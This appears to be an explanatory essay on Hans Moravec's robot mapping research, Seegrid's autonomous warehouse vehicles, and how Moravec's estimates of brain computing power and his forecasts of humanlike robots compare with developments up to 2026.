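The vehicles Seegrid sold were less independent. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Industrial Transport by 3D Map (2,000 MIPS)*, Seegrid's first products recorded routes and replayed them on command. A manager at the grocery chain Giant Eagle told Fortune (2015) that you walk with the vehicle once to show it what to do. This removed the need for wires, markers and a specialist installer, which had been the main expense of older systems. But someone still had to teach the vehicles the route, so they achieved only part of what Moravec had meant by free ranging. TribLive reported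 that Seegrid bought ordinary industrial trucks, fitted them with its cameras, and added laser sensors that stopped a truck if anyone came too close.

Seegrid filed for bankruptcy in October 2014 with more than $45 million of debt, after a fight for control between Giant Eagle and investors led by a former chief executive, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A judge approved a rescue plan in January 2015, under which Giant Eagle exchanged debt for shares. Robohub put Giant Eagle's resulting stake at 40%, though TribLive called it the majority shareholder.

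Seegrid recovered and expanded from vehicles that tow carts to ones that lift pallets. It launched an autonomous forklift in February 2021 (Forkliftaction, *Seegrid launches autonomous forklift*, 2021) and later raised $50 million to develop more (Automated Warehouse, *Seegrid raises $50M to expand automated lift truck line*). It announced a smaller, cheaper model ahead of a 2026 trade show (Robotics 24/7, *MODEX 2026*).

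Seegrid (2026) announced that its vehicles had driven 20 million miles (32 million km) in customers' buildings. The company also told Forkliftaction, for *Seegrid's AMRs mark 20 million autonomous miles* (2026), that the vehicles had caused no recordable safety incidents. Robotics Press' company profile, *Seegrid*, lists more than 2,000 towing vehicles at over 200 sites, far more than Denning's few dozen. None of these figures gives the distance between navigation failures, which Moravec had used to judge his own robots. Still, customers who rejected robots for getting lost once a month would probably not support a fleet this large unless it were much more reliable.

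Seegrid's vehicles probably still use evidence grids. An undated article from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute credits Moravec with the core vision technology in all of Seegrid's vehicles at the time. According to the Robotics Press profile, the current ones locate themselves with a 3D occupancy grid and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If so, Seegrid has kept the grid but added lidar, which it once advertised doing without.

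Elsewhere, neural networks now produce many 3D occupancy maps. In self-driving research, a network uses pictures from cameras around the car to estimate which cells of the space around it are full, and often labels them as road, vehicle or vegetation. Tesla described a network of this kind in 2022. Researchers usually train these networks on large collections of driving data, often with lidar measurements as the correct answers. Moravec's program learned only a dozen or so settings and calculated the rest from the geometry of the cameras. It needed many views to build a map, whereas a trained network can estimate one from images taken at a single moment and fill in hidden surfaces based on typical scenes it has learned from. That makes the network faster, but it can be wrong about an unusual object.

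### The mass market arrives without 3D maps

Moravec had expected home robots to follow the industrial machines. In *Autonomous Free-Ranging Utility Robots for Mass Market before 2005*, Moravec (1998) predicted that the first product would be a basketball-sized "navigation head", with cameras all round, that manufacturers could fit to existing vehicles. A small vacuum cleaner that could learn its way around a home might follow. Carnegie Mellon University's *Mass Market Mobile Utility Robots by 2005* dates the vacuum cleaners to around 2005, with more capable home robots that could handle objects coming later.

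By August 2003 Moravec had moved the date back. He thought reliable utility robots were less than a decade away, and that his own system, which then cost several thousand dollars, would fall to a consumer price within five to ten years.

Robot vacuum cleaners reached a mass market at about the time Moravec first forecast, but other companies made them, without using his method. Electrolux's Trilobite navigated by ultrasound and cost over $1,500. iRobot's Roomba, introduced in 2002, cost far less and moved in a random pattern, as The New Atlantis reported. According to a United Nations report cited there, total sales of domestic work robots through 2001 came to about 21,500, and buyers might take 700,000 more by 2005. Moravec had called such simple navigation "a serious impediment", because the machines missed areas and got stuck. Buyers evidently put up with this at a low enough price. Navigation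 errors matter more in a warehouse, where a lost truck holds up other people's work, than in a home, where a vacuum cleaner can cover a missed patch the next day.

More versatile household robots did not arrive on the same schedule. In May 2005, Joe Engelberger, who had sold the first industrial robot arm, told a robotics conference that he was "surprised and disappointed" by their absence, according to Network World's *A robot in your future?* (2005).

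Vacuum cleaners that mapped their rooms came later, and the early ones used flat maps. In 2003 Moravec acknowledged that laser scanners were "a first solution" to free navigation, but they cost about $5,000 each and he expected the price to fall only slowly. In 2010 Neato Robotics began selling a mapping vacuum cleaner for about $400 that used a small spinning laser, simpler than those scanners.

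## How did the robot work lead to forecasts of humanlike machines, and how have they fared?

Moravec and his thesis adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, disagreed about why computers were not yet intelligent. McCarthy, who had founded the university's AI laboratory, studied programs that reason. He thought existing computers were fast enough but researchers lacked the ideas to program them. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

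Moravec had spent years trying to make a computer see, and thought the computer was far too slow. In the preface to *Robot*, posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he recalled that the Stanford mainframe took seconds to touch every point in a picture of a million points, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. Human vision does much more every tenth of a second.

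McCarthy (2007) still held in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that if a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to match a person, its programmers do not yet understand the task.

### Why seeing is harder than reasoning

In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford and MIT connected cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described the result as a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, while the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. The gap remained in 1991, when two Carnegie Mellon computers played chess at grandmaster level but robots could not reliably pick up the pieces.

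Researchers now use the name Moravec's paradox for the observation that computers need far less computation to reason than to see and move, even though people find reasoning harder. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, although until recently nothing else could do it better.

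Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception. This would explain why researchers who studied reasoning could find a 1 MIPS machine fast enough, while those who studied vision could find it far too slow.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computing became steadily cheaper between 1960 and 1990, yet the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, attributed this to shrinking budgets. Military funding gave researchers access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but they had to use $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade.

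By 1990 even a $1,000 personal computer ran at 1 MIPS. Researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so further progress finally gave them faster machines. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the speed of these machines at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field could have progressed faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers. Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, and that the special machines it did get were hard to use. At Thinking Machines in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on a computer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the 20 MIPS workstation on his desk.

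The table sets computer speed against what the Cart and the lab's later programs could do.

| Year | Speed | Ability | Moravec's animal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1 MIPS | Map a few dozen points and drive 20 metres in five hours | Slug |
| 1984 | 1 MIPS | Cross a nine-metre room by sonar grid with under a minute of computing | |
| About 1990 | 10–20 MIPS | Map corridors in real time and drive about 1,000 metres between failures | Tiniest fish or medium insect |
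| 1996 | 100 MIPS | Map an office in 3D, taking up to five seconds per pair of pictures | |
| 2000–2002 | 1,000 MIPS | Build 3D maps that look almost like photographs, with no long drives yet | Guppy |

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) compared the Cart's map with one the lab had just made. Each map came from about 20 sets of stereo pictures. The Cart's program had half a megabyte of memory and located a few dozen points, while the new program had 500 megabytes and measured about 100,000 distances.

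Better methods contributed along with faster computers. The 1984 grid program needed far less computing than the Cart's stereo program and ran on a machine of about the same speed. The 1992 program's methods made 3D mapping about 100 times faster. Faster hardware alone would have taken nearly seven years to match that gain, even if speeds doubled every year.

The 1996 program shows how much the methods had improved. At 1 MIPS it would have needed up to about eight minutes for each pair of pictures, while the Cart had spent 10 to 15 minutes on every step. A computer as fast as the Cart's could therefore have built dense 3D maps at about the Cart's pace with enough memory. But the office map had four million cells, so even at one byte per cell it would have needed eight times the memory the Cart's program had.

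McCarthy was therefore partly right about Moravec's own field. But the lab would have struggled to develop these programs on a 1 MIPS machine, because it had to run them repeatedly, for weeks in the case of the sonar sensor model.

### From a retina to a brain

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) first estimated how fast a humanlike machine would have to be, basing his figure on the whole visual system. He reckoned that this system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a complete million-point image. A PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the time, took at least 160 seconds to do one, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow.

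For *Mind Children* he started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

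1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

*Mind Children* scaled the retina's figure up to 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain, a factor of 10,000. In 2004 Moravec wrote that he had scaled by the number of neurons. But in *Robot* he gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so his 2004 account may leave out a step.

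In *Robot*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put its power at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist whose comments appeared alongside Hanson's, doubted that the retina could represent the brain, because the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense 3D network that may do much more computing. Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume. He wrote that a neuron count would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too small, but by his own numbers it would be 10 to 100 times too large. His separate estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure.

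Moravec accepted that the retina was atypical, but knew of no other part of the brain that he could compare convincingly with a program. He defended scaling by volume because two small neurons can evolve in place of one large one using the same resources, and a large neuron with many connections may do the work of dozens of simple ones. He thought his estimate could be too high, because the retina may have evolved to do more computing than the same volume of average brain tissue, or too low, because the retina's need to be thin and transparent may have limited it.

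Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. This is weak evidence, since nobody had measured that efficiency and many other values would have seemed just as plausible.

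Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compared several ways of estimating the answer. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times the figure in *Robot*, would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, needing ten times the power delays the forecast date by only about five years. But Carlsmith also allowed a chance of up to 10% that more than 10²¹ operations a second are needed, which would delay it by at least 35 years.

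### From speed to dates

Moravec's early forecasts depended on how much money he thought people would spend. In 1978 he argued that a crash programme linking a million microprocessors could close the gap between machines and humans in ten years. By about 1980 he expected a supercomputer to do it in about 20 years. In *Superhumanism*, the journalist Charles Platt reports that Moravec later told him his assumptions in the 1970s had been "overoptimistic".

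Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that if the price of computing kept falling as it had in the past, $10 million supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. These dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. The preface to *Robot* and his 2004 recollection both give the personal computer's price as $10,000 instead of the $1,000 in *Mind Children*.

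*Robot* raised the estimate of the computing power needed tenfold, but the forecast date hardly changed because computing had been getting cheaper faster. A personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997 and had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. Computers would reach the target in 2017 if speeds doubled every year, as in the 1990s, in 2027 if they doubled every 18 months, as in the 1980s, and in 2037 if they doubled every two years, as they had before that. Moravec predicted the hardware before 2030. The preface to *Robot* allowed about ten years longer for humanlike competence.

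This schedule assumed that software would keep up. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed limited progress there. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought progress depended on how much knowledge a program contained, and faster computers might do little to help with those.

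Moravec insisted that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", though he agreed that other limits would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. In a simple model, he imagined 1,000 researchers who would reach human-level AI in year 20. Firing all but ten and giving each of those ten a supercomputer would provide enough computing speed by year 14, but he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model therefore needed to include how many trials AI would take and what each would cost.

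Recent progress has depended on methods even more than Moravec expected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year, compared with the yearly doubling of hardware that Moravec saw in the 1990s.

This does not make McCarthy right about old computers. Training the largest AI models takes around 10²⁶ operations, which would take a 1 MIPS computer about three trillion years.

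### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected humanlike machines to develop over four generations of universal robots, each with roughly the brainpower of a more advanced animal than the last. The speeds below are from his 2000 article. The earlier dates are from his 1991 essay, and he gave Platt the later ones.

| Generation | Speed (MIPS) | Animal | New ability | 1991 date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
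| First | 5,000 | Lizard | Follows programs for simple chores | 2000–2010 | 2010 |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from success and failure | 2010–2020 | 2020 |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world | 2020–2030 | 2030 |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | Reasons abstractly about that world | 2030–2040 | 2040 |

Suppose a robot chopping beef keeps banging its elbow on a kitchen cabinet. The owner of a first-generation robot would have to move it or ask the manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation robot would have several ways of doing each step, and every collision would make it less likely to choose that way again, so it would gradually switch to its other hand. A third-generation robot would bang its elbow only in simulation. A fourth-generation robot would combine the simulator with a reasoning program, which could use the simulator's organised description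 of the kitchen instead of raw camera data.

By 2003 Moravec had changed his forecast for the first generation of robots, moving its arrival to 2020 and raising its computing speed to 10,000 MIPS. He had also raised the predicted speed of the fourth generation to 300 million MIPS.

Moravec expected humanlike machines eventually to replace people in every essential job and then to succeed them. He called them humanity's "mind children", and thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Before that, people might live in comfortable retirement, supported by taxes on automated companies. Many readers were appalled. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose described some of its ideas as "horrific".

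### The forecasts in late 2026

The hardware forecast was close. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, launched in 2017 at $699, exceeded the 10 trillion operations a second given in *Mind Children*. Nvidia rates its RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at $999, at about 56 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, more than half the figure in *Robot*. The card is about twice as fast at the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI. From the personal computers of 1997 to the RTX 5080, speed doubled about every 18 months.

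These prices are for the card alone, and a graphics card reaches such speeds only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. Vision programs do a lot of this, so the comparison with the retina is reasonable. A general-purpose processor is much slower. One with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, runs at 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of the target.

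Memory is further behind. Moravec estimated that the brain stores the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and the RTX 5080 has about 16,000.

Mach

ine reasoning came earlier than Moravec had forecast. In 1998 he cited a program that had run for five weeks at 50 MIPS to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

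Moravec had expected humanlike reasoning to come last, built on robots that could already see, move and simulate the world. Language models instead learned to reason mainly from text, without bodies. Training them also took much more computing than his $1,000 machine could supply. At 100 trillion operations a second, that machine would need about 30,000 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Moravec had foreseen that manufacturers would train robots on large computers and copy the results, but the computers he suggested were only about 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own and would still need about 30 years for the same run.

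Robots' physical skills are well behind Moravec's schedule. General-purpose robots for simple chores did not become common by 2010 or by the revised date of 2020. Automated driving has progressed further, and Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

A robot that does chores would have to handle objects very reliably. One that picked up an object every minute and succeeded 99% of the time would still fail about once every 100 minutes, but Moravec's customers had wanted six months without trouble.

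A shortage of computing power, as Moravec measured it, does not easily explain the delay. He thought 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS would be enough for the first universal robots, and desktop computers passed 10,000 MIPS by about 2006. Either he set the requirement much too low, or robots needed something else, such as better hands or enough examples to learn from.
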